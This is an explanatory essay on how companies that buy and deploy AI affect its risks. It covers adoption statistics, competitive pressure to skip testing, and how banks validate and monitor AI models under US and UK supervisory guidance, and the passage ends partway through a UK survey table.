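# How the companies that buy and deploy AI affect its risks

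## What a company decides when it adopts AI

Most workplaces get artificial intelligence from outside. A company buys software with a model inside it, subscribes to a chatbot, or lets its staff use a free one. Free tools and bought-in software are the most common routes among British businesses, according to the ONS, the UK's statistics office. How much harm a model does therefore depends both on the organisation that trains it and on the separate one that decides what work to give it and who looks at the results.

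### From developer to patient

A developer is a company that trains an AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A vendor sells the finished product to the firm that will use it, and may be the developer or a company that builds on the developer's model. A deployer is the firm or institution that uses the system in its own work. It is the buyer while it is still choosing and negotiating.

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model. A vendor of hospital record software uses the model to add a feature that condenses a patient's chart into one page. A hospital that already runs the software switches the feature on. One summary leaves out a penicillin allergy that a nurse recorded eight years earlier. A doctor in a hurry relies on the summary when prescribing, and the patient has an allergic reaction.

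Any of the three organisations could have prevented this. The developer could have trained a model that drops fewer details. The vendor could have shown allergies in a separate box, straight from the database. The hospital could have told doctors to open the full chart before prescribing. The patient could have done very little, and may not know that a model was involved. Of the three organisations, only the hospital knows how rushed that ward is and how its doctors use the summaries.

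A company can be both the developer and the deployer of an AI system, as when a bank trains its own fraud model. Some companies also now build software that they would otherwise have bought from a vendor. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,719 people worldwide by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. A company that does this also takes on the testing that the vendor would have done.

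*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model in which one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose customer-service chatbot might give unqualified legal advice when a traveller asks about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training and decides how much to sell. The provider's spending improves the AI model for every agency, while an agency's spending improves only its own copy. Tsoy's main version assumes the agencies bear the whole cost of accidents, because a provider does not fully control how its customers adapt and use the AI model. This is a simplification, since contracts and courts can divide the cost differently, but it fits the hospital case in one respect, because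 the hospital, as the deployer, is with the patient when something goes wrong.

### What the deployer chooses

The first choice is whether to adopt AI at all, and companies do not always make it deliberately. ONS found in mid-2026 that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. The two figures measure different things, but part of the gap probably comes from employees using tools their employer never chose. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. It notes that workers sometimes use AI without any formal adoption by the firm. If doctors paste notes into a free chatbot, their hospital takes on a risk even though it never bought or tested the tool and has no contract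 for it.

A company also decides which tasks to give the AI. The same model can draft a letter about parking or summarise a patient's chart before surgery, and a mistake in the chart summary can do far more harm. So far, most American firms that use AI have kept to a narrow range of uses. In the Census data, 57% of adopters use AI in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

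Besides choosing what the system works on, a company decides how much it may do on its own. A hospital can let the model suggest a reply to a patient, send the reply unless a nurse objects within an hour, or send it at once. Most companies still allow AI little autonomy. Two thirds of American adopters use it only to help people with tasks. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports on a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized European companies, in which users of AI or automated management tools described only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

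Those figures don't measure how well people check the AI's output. "A doctor reviews every summary" can mean that the doctor compares each one with the chart, or just clicks a box to dismiss it. The deployer determines which happens, partly through its instructions but mostly through how much time it allows. It also chooses who checks the output and whether that person sees the source material.

Finally, a deployer has to decide when it would stop using the system, which is easiest to do before launch. A hospital might write down that it will switch the summaries off if a monthly audit of 200 summaries finds more than four serious omissions. Without such a rule, people will argue about whether each incident was a one-off. Stopping also gets harder with time, because staff lose the habit of the old method and managers may have cut the jobs that supported it. And if the vendor replaces the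 underlying model, any earlier audits were of a system the hospital no longer uses.

### Exposure

These choices can be put into one rough quantity. Exposure is the expected harm from a system in use:

exposure = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per uncaught error

Suppose a hospital uses the summary feature 100,000 times a year, the model makes an error in 1% of those uses, and each error that staff miss costs $2,000 on average. The model then makes 1,000 errors a year. If staff catch half of them, 500 get through and exposure is $1,000,000. If staff catch 90%, 100 get through and exposure is $200,000, with the same model. If staff still caught only half, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.2% to achieve the same fivefold reduction.

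Better checking also costs money. Spread over 100,000 uses, the $800,000 difference is $8 a use, which buys about three minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. If the more careful review takes less time than that, it saves the hospital money, provided that the hospital bears the whole loss (law and contracts determine who pays for harm). A hospital that expects to bear a quarter of the loss would spend no more than about 50 seconds on the review.

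A change in one of the four factors can also change the others. Suppose the vendor switches to a better model and the error rate halves, to 0.5%. Doctors now meet a mistake once in 200 summaries instead of once in 100, and they may start to skim. If they then catch 60% of errors instead of 90%, 200 errors get through instead of 100, and exposure doubles to $400,000 despite the better model. How far attention slips will vary by task and by ward, so a deployer has to measure it. Managers are also tempted to use a more reliable system for more things, which raises the first factor.

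Tsoy's model treats the first two factors in much the same way. Accidents grow in proportion to the amount of text the AI processes, and their probability falls as the volume of safety training data grows, with each extra batch helping less than the last. Data from the deployer's own work lowers that probability more than the provider's data does, because it is closer to the task. But firms in the model reduce accidents through further training. The model does not separately include the share of errors that people catch, which a hospital could change next week.

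Exposure is an average, so it doesn't show whether losses are spread out or arrive together. Five hundred errors of $2,000 each, scattered over a year, give the same figure as a single bad week that costs $1,000,000. A hospital can absorb the scattered errors in its ordinary budget. The bad week might follow from one faulty update that drops allergies from every summary, and the losses would arrive before anyone had noticed a pattern, both there and at every other hospital with the same product. Exposure also depends on whose losses go into the formula's last factor. If the hospital enters only its own legal bills and lost revenue, the figure leaves out the patient's pain and lost wages, along with any losses to people who have no dealings with the hospital.

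The exposure from using AI to summarise charts should be compared with the exposure from doctors doing it by hand, worked out in the same way, because doctors also miss allergies. A large exposure alone does not settle whether to adopt AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, makes a similar point from an investor's perspective, arguing that a deployment's error rates, human review and full operating cost should be judged against those of the previous workflow under similar conditions.

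### How many companies use AI

National statistics offices count the companies that use AI, a much cruder measure than exposure but one that shows where deployers are. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks. For the two weeks to October 4, 2026, 24.6% of businesses with employees said they had used AI in some business function, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to the Census series in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation by the consultant Kent Applied. An executive order then led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence", followed by the old name in brackets (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Under the new wording, the share was 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1.

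AI use varies widely by sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the spring rate at 39.7% in the information sector (which includes publishing, broadcasting and software), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. The national rate at the time was 19.8%. Health care and social assistance reached 27.6% in early October, then 25.3% under the new wording. It is hard to tell how much of that drop came from the wording and how much from noise in a smaller sample. Either way, banks, hospitals and media companies all belong to sectors that have adopted AI faster than American business as a whole.

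European statistical offices report higher shares, partly because their headline figures leave out the smallest firms. In Germany, 37% of companies with at least ten employees use AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Britain the share is 35%, roughly triple that of late 2023, and it ranges from 13% in construction to 58% in information and communication. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that Eurostat's figure for the whole EU was 20% in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

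Consultancies publish far larger numbers. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. Much of the difference comes from who answers the surveys. Of McKinsey's respondents, 36% work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workers. They are also the most likely to use AI. Willison's averages of the Census data put their adoption rate at 40.7%, compared with 23.3% for firms with one to four employees. The overall adoption rate is therefore higher when firms are weighted by number of employees than when each firm counts equally.

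Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025 whose results differ widely depending on what they measured. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI, according to senior executives. Allen thinks sampling and weighting explain most of the spread, but they may explain less. When the Census researchers weighted their survey by employment, the share rose from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%.

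The rest presumably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it widened the question to any business function, the reported share of manufacturers using AI rose by 159%. Executives may also count uses that a more cautious respondent would leave out, and Allen suggests that they now feel some pressure to say yes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms use AI and that the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

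Payment records measure AI purchases without relying on what people say. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and as Benaich notes, they cover Ramp's customers, who may not resemble businesses in general. A payment also does not show that anyone used the product.

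The official surveys are the better guide to the share of companies that have become deployers, while the employment-weighted figures come closer to the chance that a given worker, patient or customer deals with a company that uses AI. Neither is a good measure of how heavily companies use it. Only 10% of British adopters with ten or more staff describe their use as extensive. Large companies are moving faster with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps and can act in other software. Among McKinsey's respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, the share who report scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. An agent can take several steps before anyone looks at the result, so a person has fewer chances to catch an error.

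## How competition pushes companies to deploy early

A bank that spends six months testing an AI system on its own cases can't use the system during that time. If a rival skips the tests, it can cut prices or answer customers faster in the meantime. The bank's managers may know that testing would catch expensive errors and still decide that they can't wait.

### A game with two firms

In an example with made-up numbers, two firms each choose whether to test an AI system first or deploy it at once. If both test, each earns 10. If both deploy at once, neither takes customers from the other and both pay for mistakes that testing would have caught, so each earns 6. If only one deploys at once, it wins some of its rival's customers and earns 12, while the rival earns 4.

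| | Rival tests first | Rival deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests first** | 10 | 4 |
| **Firm deploys at once** | 12 | 6 |

If the rival tests, the firm earns 12 by deploying at once and 10 by testing. If the rival deploys at once, the firm earns 6 by doing the same and 4 by testing. The firm earns 2 more by deploying at once, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both deploy at once and each earns 6, although each would earn 10 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Informal promises to test would not solve the problem, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

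Now suppose that deploying untested costs a firm a further 3, perhaps because it has to compensate customers whom the system harms. If its rival tests, a firm that deploys untested now earns 9, less than the 10 it would earn by testing. If its rival also deploys untested, it earns 3, less than the 4 it would earn by testing. Testing is now better whatever the rival does, so both firms test and earn 10, and neither has to pay the 3.

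A firm tests before deploying if skipping the tests would add more than 2 to the costs it bears itself. If the expected harm from untested deployment is 6 and the firm pays for half of it, its extra cost is 3 and it tests. If it pays for a quarter, its extra cost is 1.5 and it deploys at once.

The outcome also depends on how much a firm gains by deploying first. Suppose customers are wary of a firm that goes first, so that deploying alone earns 9 instead of 12, and there is no extra cost. Each firm then does best by matching its rival. It earns 10 rather than 9 by testing if the rival tests, and 6 rather than 4 by deploying if the rival deploys. A firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, and a believable assurance that the rival is testing would be enough to make it test too.

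Real markets usually have more than two firms, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a similar dilemma for any number of them. In the model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving in wages, but the workers it lays off spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the sector. In a market of ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost through its own layoffs, compared with half in a market of two. The more competitors there are, the further firms automate beyond the level that would maximise their joint profit. In one numerical example, where AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, firms in a market with very many competitors automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively.

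This argument is theoretical, and the harm in it is lost demand, which is a different problem from untested AI. But the reasoning should apply to any harm that rivals share. If one bank's chatbot gives disastrous advice and people become wary of every bank's chatbot, the bank responsible bears only part of the damage. The reasoning would not apply to harm that the firm bears in full, such as through lawsuits, because the number of competitors doesn't change how much of that harm the firm bears.

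### Copying rivals and satisfying investors

A firm may follow its rivals even if it isn't afraid of losing customers to them. When several hospitals buy the same system, another hospital may infer that they looked into it and liked what they found. That is reasonable if they did. But suppose that only two of ten hospitals tested the system, and the other eight bought it because the first two had. An eleventh hospital sees ten buyers, though only two of them tested the system, and its patients may be quite different from the patients at those two. If it also buys without testing, the next hospital sees eleven buyers.

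Boards and investors can also push companies to deploy early. A chief executive who waits while competitors announce AI projects has to keep explaining the delay, but if they deploy when everyone else does and the project fails, they can point out that competitors made the same choice. Deploying early can therefore be safer for the executive even when testing first would be better for the company.

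There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) estimates that adoption among these large listed American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Among technology companies, those with more advanced adoption tend to have a higher market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Investors may be rewarding AI use, or highly valued companies may have more money to spend on it. The study also finds that profits dip before they rise (a "J-curve") at firms that build AI deeply into their processes. Impatient investors may dislike that dip, so any pressure from them may favour AI projects a company can announce quickly over ones that take years to pay off.

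### What executives report

In autumn 2025, North Carolina State University and AICPA-CIMA, an accountants' association, surveyed 1,735 executives around the world. Beasley, Branson and Pagach's *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* reports that 33% of those in finance, insurance and real estate were "mostly" or "extensively" concerned that competitors were using generative AI more effectively. The press release, AICPA and CIMA's *Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026), describes this as a worry that competitors "will outpace them", although the survey question was about the present.

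The financial sector's figure is close to the 30% for all respondents, and with 377 people in the financial group, the three-point gap could easily be chance. Listed companies were more worried, at 38%. Size alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the figure for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue was 32%. Pressure from investors is one possible reason. Concern was lower among non-profits (21%) and government bodies (23%), which mostly have fewer rivals.

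Using AI heavily does not appear to ease executives' worries about competition. Where AI was already having a large effect on the business model, 54% of executives were concerned about competitors. Companies that adopt AI may learn how much their rivals could gain from it, or the most worried companies may adopt it first.

All the answers are self-reported, and AICPA-CIMA provides AI training, so it has something to gain if executives feel behind. The published questions also don't cover whether a company had shortened its tests because of a rival. Executives worried about the technology as well as their competitors, and 31% of the financial group ranked AI among their organisation's ten biggest risks.

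A smaller survey, *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (Atobishi and Nosratabadi, 2026), links competition to companies' behaviour, though again only as executives describe it. It covered 245 senior executives in Saudi Arabia. Organisations with more money and technical skill experimented more with AI, and this link was stronger where executives reported more competitive pressure. The same executives supplied every measure, so those enthusiastic about AI may well have rated all of them highly.

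### How firms respond to news about rivals

Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, added one to a regular European Central Bank survey in late 2025 and analysed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. They asked each firm to estimate what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Most firms guessed too low, by 14 percentage points on average for their own country. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true shares. Those firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others.

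News about domestic firms accounted for the response. For each percentage point that a firm raised its estimate of the share of domestic peers that would invest, its own planned AI share rose by 0.57 points. Changes in beliefs about foreign firms had no statistically significant effect. In the table above, news about a rival's plans would not change a firm's decision, because deploying at once was best whatever the rival did. The reaction fits better with a game in which firms want to match each other, or with firms treating their peers' investment as a sign that AI is profitable.

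To separate these two explanations, Baumann and colleagues compared markets. A monopolist can still learn from what other firms do, but it has no competitor to fear. The response was about twice as strong in less concentrated markets as in more concentrated ones (0.80 against 0.42), and among smaller firms as among larger ones (0.84 against 0.43), as one would expect if competition matters. However, the estimates for less concentrated markets and smaller firms are statistically weak, and the researchers treat the comparison as only suggestive.

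An earlier experiment gives reason for caution. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms. The information raised the share of firms intending to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The effects were, if anything, somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, the opposite of the later result, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part.

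Both experiments measured stated plans, which firms may not carry out. A larger AI budget also doesn't necessarily mean less testing, since a firm could spend the extra money on evaluation.

In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff followed German firms for a year after giving them randomly assigned information about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. The information made firms more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity. It also made them more likely to be using AI a year later if the person answering had a lot of authority over decisions, which suggests that expected profit is a motive for adoption. Competition affected pricing, as firms that already used AI cut their prices after hearing about competitors' adoption. Firms that had not yet adopted AI raised their business expectations, which is hard to reconcile with a simple fear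 of being left behind.

Sales records don't depend on what companies choose to report. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's customer records to date listed companies' first adoption of its enterprise product. Companies that had built up more software and research spending per employee were more likely to adopt, which fits the idea that companies able to get the most from AI buy it first. But the data come from a seller and cover only its own product. The analysis also doesn't measure what each company's rivals were doing, so competition could still explain part of the timing.

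The best-supported claim is that firms plan to spend more on AI when they learn that similar firms nearby have invested. None of this work isolates how much competitive pressure shortens testing.

### A race in the laboratory

One experiment did let people trade safety for speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

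A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had made the unsafe choice, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60%, and participants' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and that those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead.

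The second pattern, which gave the paper its title, is the weaker of the two. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being further ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices. That result was only just significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these associations as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

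The participants played the role of developers, but deployers are in a different position. A bank that falls behind can often buy the product its rival uses, and it can test that product on past cases while the rival discovers the problems in live use.

Falling behind can also make people give up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, another laboratory experiment, players who were behind invested the least and those who were tied invested the most. Catching up in that experiment required investment, whereas in the AI race experiment the unsafe choice was both faster and better paid. A lagging firm may therefore be most tempted to cut corners when doing so is an easy way to catch up.

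### The case for waiting

Waiting can be profitable because AI systems keep improving. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy now, run a pilot or wait. Its key assumption is that a firm that deploys today benefits from only part of later progress, because it has built its processes around the older system.

Suppose installing a system costs 12, today's system earns 10 a year, and the best one on sale next year will earn 20. A firm that installs now captures 30% of the improvement, so its system earns 13 next year. Over the two years it makes 10 + 13 − 12 = 11. A firm that waits makes 20 − 12 = 8, so it is better to install now. If next year's system will earn 25 instead, a firm makes 12.5 by installing now and 13 by waiting. In this case, faster progress makes waiting the better choice even though it also makes AI more valuable.

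A pilot can do better still. Suppose it costs 1 and teaches the firm enough to earn 10% more from next year's system.

| | Next year's system earns 20 | Next year's system earns 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy now** | 11 | 12.5 |
| **Wait a year** | 8 | 13 |
| **Pilot, then deploy** | 9 | 14.5 |

Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves competition out of the model. If rivals took business worth 3 from any firm that hadn't yet deployed, waiting would earn only 10 and the pilot 11.5 even in the right-hand column, so deploying now would again be the best choice.

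People can also learn over time what goes wrong with a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that might turn out to be harmful after some sectors can no longer give it up. In the model, the longer the technology is used without a disaster, the less likely a disaster becomes, so society does best to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Firms can adopt it faster than is best for society because they bear only part of the damage.

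That model assumes people learn about the dangers at the same rate however many firms use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms through use. If AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 a year, the expected result of the first year is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But a year of full use shows whether the damage is real, and society stops using AI if it is. There is a 60% chance that it isn't, so the second year adds an expected benefit of 0.6. The total is +0.4, which makes full adoption worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first year. If nobody could reverse the decision, the second year would bring another expected loss of 0.2, and full adoption would be a mistake.

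Both papers are about what is best for society, but an individual firm would often prefer someone else to go first and make the discoveries. If every firm waits, nobody learns anything from use. A firm that does go first has little reason to publicise its errors, so those who wait may hear only about the failures that reach a court or a newspaper.

Most firms have probably lost little so far by waiting to deploy AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Those are self-reports, and they cover a period when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, so the next three years could be different.

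Much early adoption also stays small. Among the European firms that Baumann and colleagues studied, 32% used AI very infrequently and only 9% used it significantly. These figures don't count abandoned pilots, but they suggest that many firms that have started using AI still use it little. A company that rushes to match its rivals may be responding to little more than a few trials. In Tewari's model, dropping a pilot is a good outcome if the results are poor, since the firm has lost only what the pilot cost.

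The remaining reason to delay is the risk of failing in public. In the two-firm game, a firm gained 2 by skipping the tests. If skipping them also brings a 10% chance of a public failure that would lose the firm 30, the expected loss is 3 and the firm does better to test. If the failure would lose it only 15, the expected loss is 1.5 and the firm deploys at once. A large bank, with a regulator and millions of existing customers, is more likely to face the larger loss, which may help explain why banks limit AI agents. A start-up with few customers and little money is more likely to face the smaller loss.

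## How banks and insurers check the AI they use

Banks were testing models long before AI agents existed. They use models to decide who gets a loan, which payments look like fraud and how much capital to hold, and a bad model can lose money for years before anyone notices. In response, banks developed a routine called model risk management. A bank lists every model that informs its decisions, has someone independent test each one, and monitors it while it is in use. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described this routine in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that excludes the newest kinds of AI.

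### A fraud model from purchase to retirement

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores every card payment for fraud, and the bank blocks any payment with a high enough score. The vendor trained the model on payments from many banks, runs it on its own servers, and keeps the design secret.

A bank starts checking an AI model by recording it in an inventory, along with the person responsible for it, the version, the data it receives and the decisions it affects. This is easy when somebody had to sign a contract for the model. It is harder when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the bank already runs, or when staff use a chatbot the bank never bought. With a general-purpose language model, one department may use it to summarise complaints and another to draft loan recommendations. A tester would learn almost nothing from a single entry for the model, so the bank has to list each use.

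Next, the bank assigns the model a risk tier, which determines how much checking it gets. A model that blocks payments without human approval belongs in a high tier, since an error can leave a customer without a working card. How advanced the technology is matters less. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. A language model's tier can also go out of date without any change to the software. For example, if staff start pasting its complaint summaries into letters, errors that used to stay inside the bank will reach customers.

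Someone who did not choose the model then validates it. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise to find a model's faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Validators check whether the model's design suits its purpose and compare its output with actual outcomes.

Suppose the vendor reports that its model catches 80% of fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks 0.1% of genuine ones. The validators run it on last year's ten million payments, 10,000 of which were fraudulent. It catches only 65% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks 0.3% of the genuine ones.

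| | Vendor's figures | Bank's own test |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud caught** | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| **Fraud missed** | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| **Genuine payments blocked** | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Based on the vendor's figures, the bank would block 1.25 genuine payments for every fraud it caught, compared with 4.6 based on the bank's own data. The vendor may have been honest, since its other customers may face different kinds of fraud.

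A bank can test a vendor's model on last year's payments even if the vendor keeps the model's workings secret, but the result may be misleading if the vendor trained the model on those same payments. The bank's validators need to know when the training data ended so that they can test on later payments. To judge the model's design, they also need to know roughly which inputs it uses. Secrecy about a credit model can also cause a legal problem. American lenders must be able to tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, and a bank that receives only a score from its vendor doesn't know them.

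A language model is harder to validate even if nothing about it is secret. Validators can score a fraud model against known outcomes, but a language model that summarizes complaints has no single right answer to match, and it can give a different summary each time it gets the same prompt. Validators have to read and grade samples, and small samples can miss rare errors. If the model leaves out something serious in 1% of summaries, a random sample of 100 will contain no such error 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Validators would need to read 299 summaries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

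After validation, a manager or committee decides whether to use the model and on what conditions. Given the results above, the bank might raise the score at which it blocks a payment, text the customer instead of blocking small payments, or refuse to launch. Pressure from rivals probably does the most harm at this stage, because the people who want to launch can estimate what each week of delay costs, while the validators can only warn about errors that have not happened yet.

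Once the model is live, the bank tracks how much fraud it catches and how many genuine payments it blocks. These figures arrive late because customers may take weeks to report a fraud. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records how many good applicants the model turned away. Banks can also track measures that are available immediately, such as the share of payments blocked each hour.

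Automatic updates from the vendor can undo much of this work. If validation takes six weeks and the vendor changes the model every month, the bank never runs a version it has validated. The bank can ask for notice of changes or continued access to the old version, but whether it gets them depends on the contract. It can also detect changes itself, for example by running the same 2,000 old payments through the model every night. An unchanged model should normally give the same scores each time, so if 60 decisions change overnight, the validators know something is different, even though they can't see what. This works less well with a language model, whose answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the bank has to compare average grades over many answers.

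At some point the bank replaces the model, or the vendor withdraws it or goes out of business. Under SR 11-7, regulators expected banks to have a plan for losing a vendor's model. But a plan that nobody has tried may not work. If the bank plans to go back to its old fraud rules, they might depend on a database it has since closed, or the team that used to review payments by hand may now be half the size. The bank can test the plan by switching off the vendor's model at a quiet time, such as a Sunday, and running the fallback. Replacing a language model may also mean rewriting and retesting every prompt, since instructions that work with one model can fail with another.

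### The American change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces it. The guidance still covers validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products, but the agencies narrowed it. They expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method, whereas the 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". Supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to comply with the guidance. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and AI agents, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing.

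The exclusion means that the guidance applies when a bank scores loan applicants with a conventional machine-learning model, but not when it asks a language model for recommendations on the same applications, even though the language model is harder to test. Lending law still applies in both cases.

There are reasonable arguments for narrowing the guidance. A small bank that buys one credit model gains little from a process designed for a bank with thousands, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks need not validate their models every year. Parts of the old routine also fit language models badly, so applying them could produce more paperwork than testing. But these arguments support writing new guidance more strongly than having none, and the agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

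Meanwhile, examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), so these materials may affect more banks than anything the OCC does. By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

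People disagreed about whether that was enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee attacked related policies that had made it harder for examiners to criticise banks on any subject. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes the concern that those policies could obstruct the oversight AI risks call for.

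The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance covers other models. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human review, vendors, testing and recovery from failures.

Much of the OCC's framework resembles the routine for the fraud model, but it adds steps for agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that before launching an agent and after any material change, a bank may record what the agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also adjust how often it tests, and how independent the testers are, to suit models that a vendor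 updates continuously.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, and that nothing in it is enforceable. An examiner can ask how a bank tests its agents but can't fault the bank simply for departing from the document. SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than law, yet examiners criticised banks for weak model risk management. Well-run banks will probably prepare for the new questions, but the framework gives examiners less leverage over a bank that doesn't want to.

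### What British financial firms reported

In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published principles for how banks should manage model risk, whatever technology the models use. The PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News. Parliament's Treasury Committee still accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened. The Bank's deputy governor rejected that description in a letter to the committee (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

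The best evidence on what firms do comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. They published the results in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The survey covers 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, of which 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. The table combines figures from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

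| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms using AI** | 58% | 75% | 86% |
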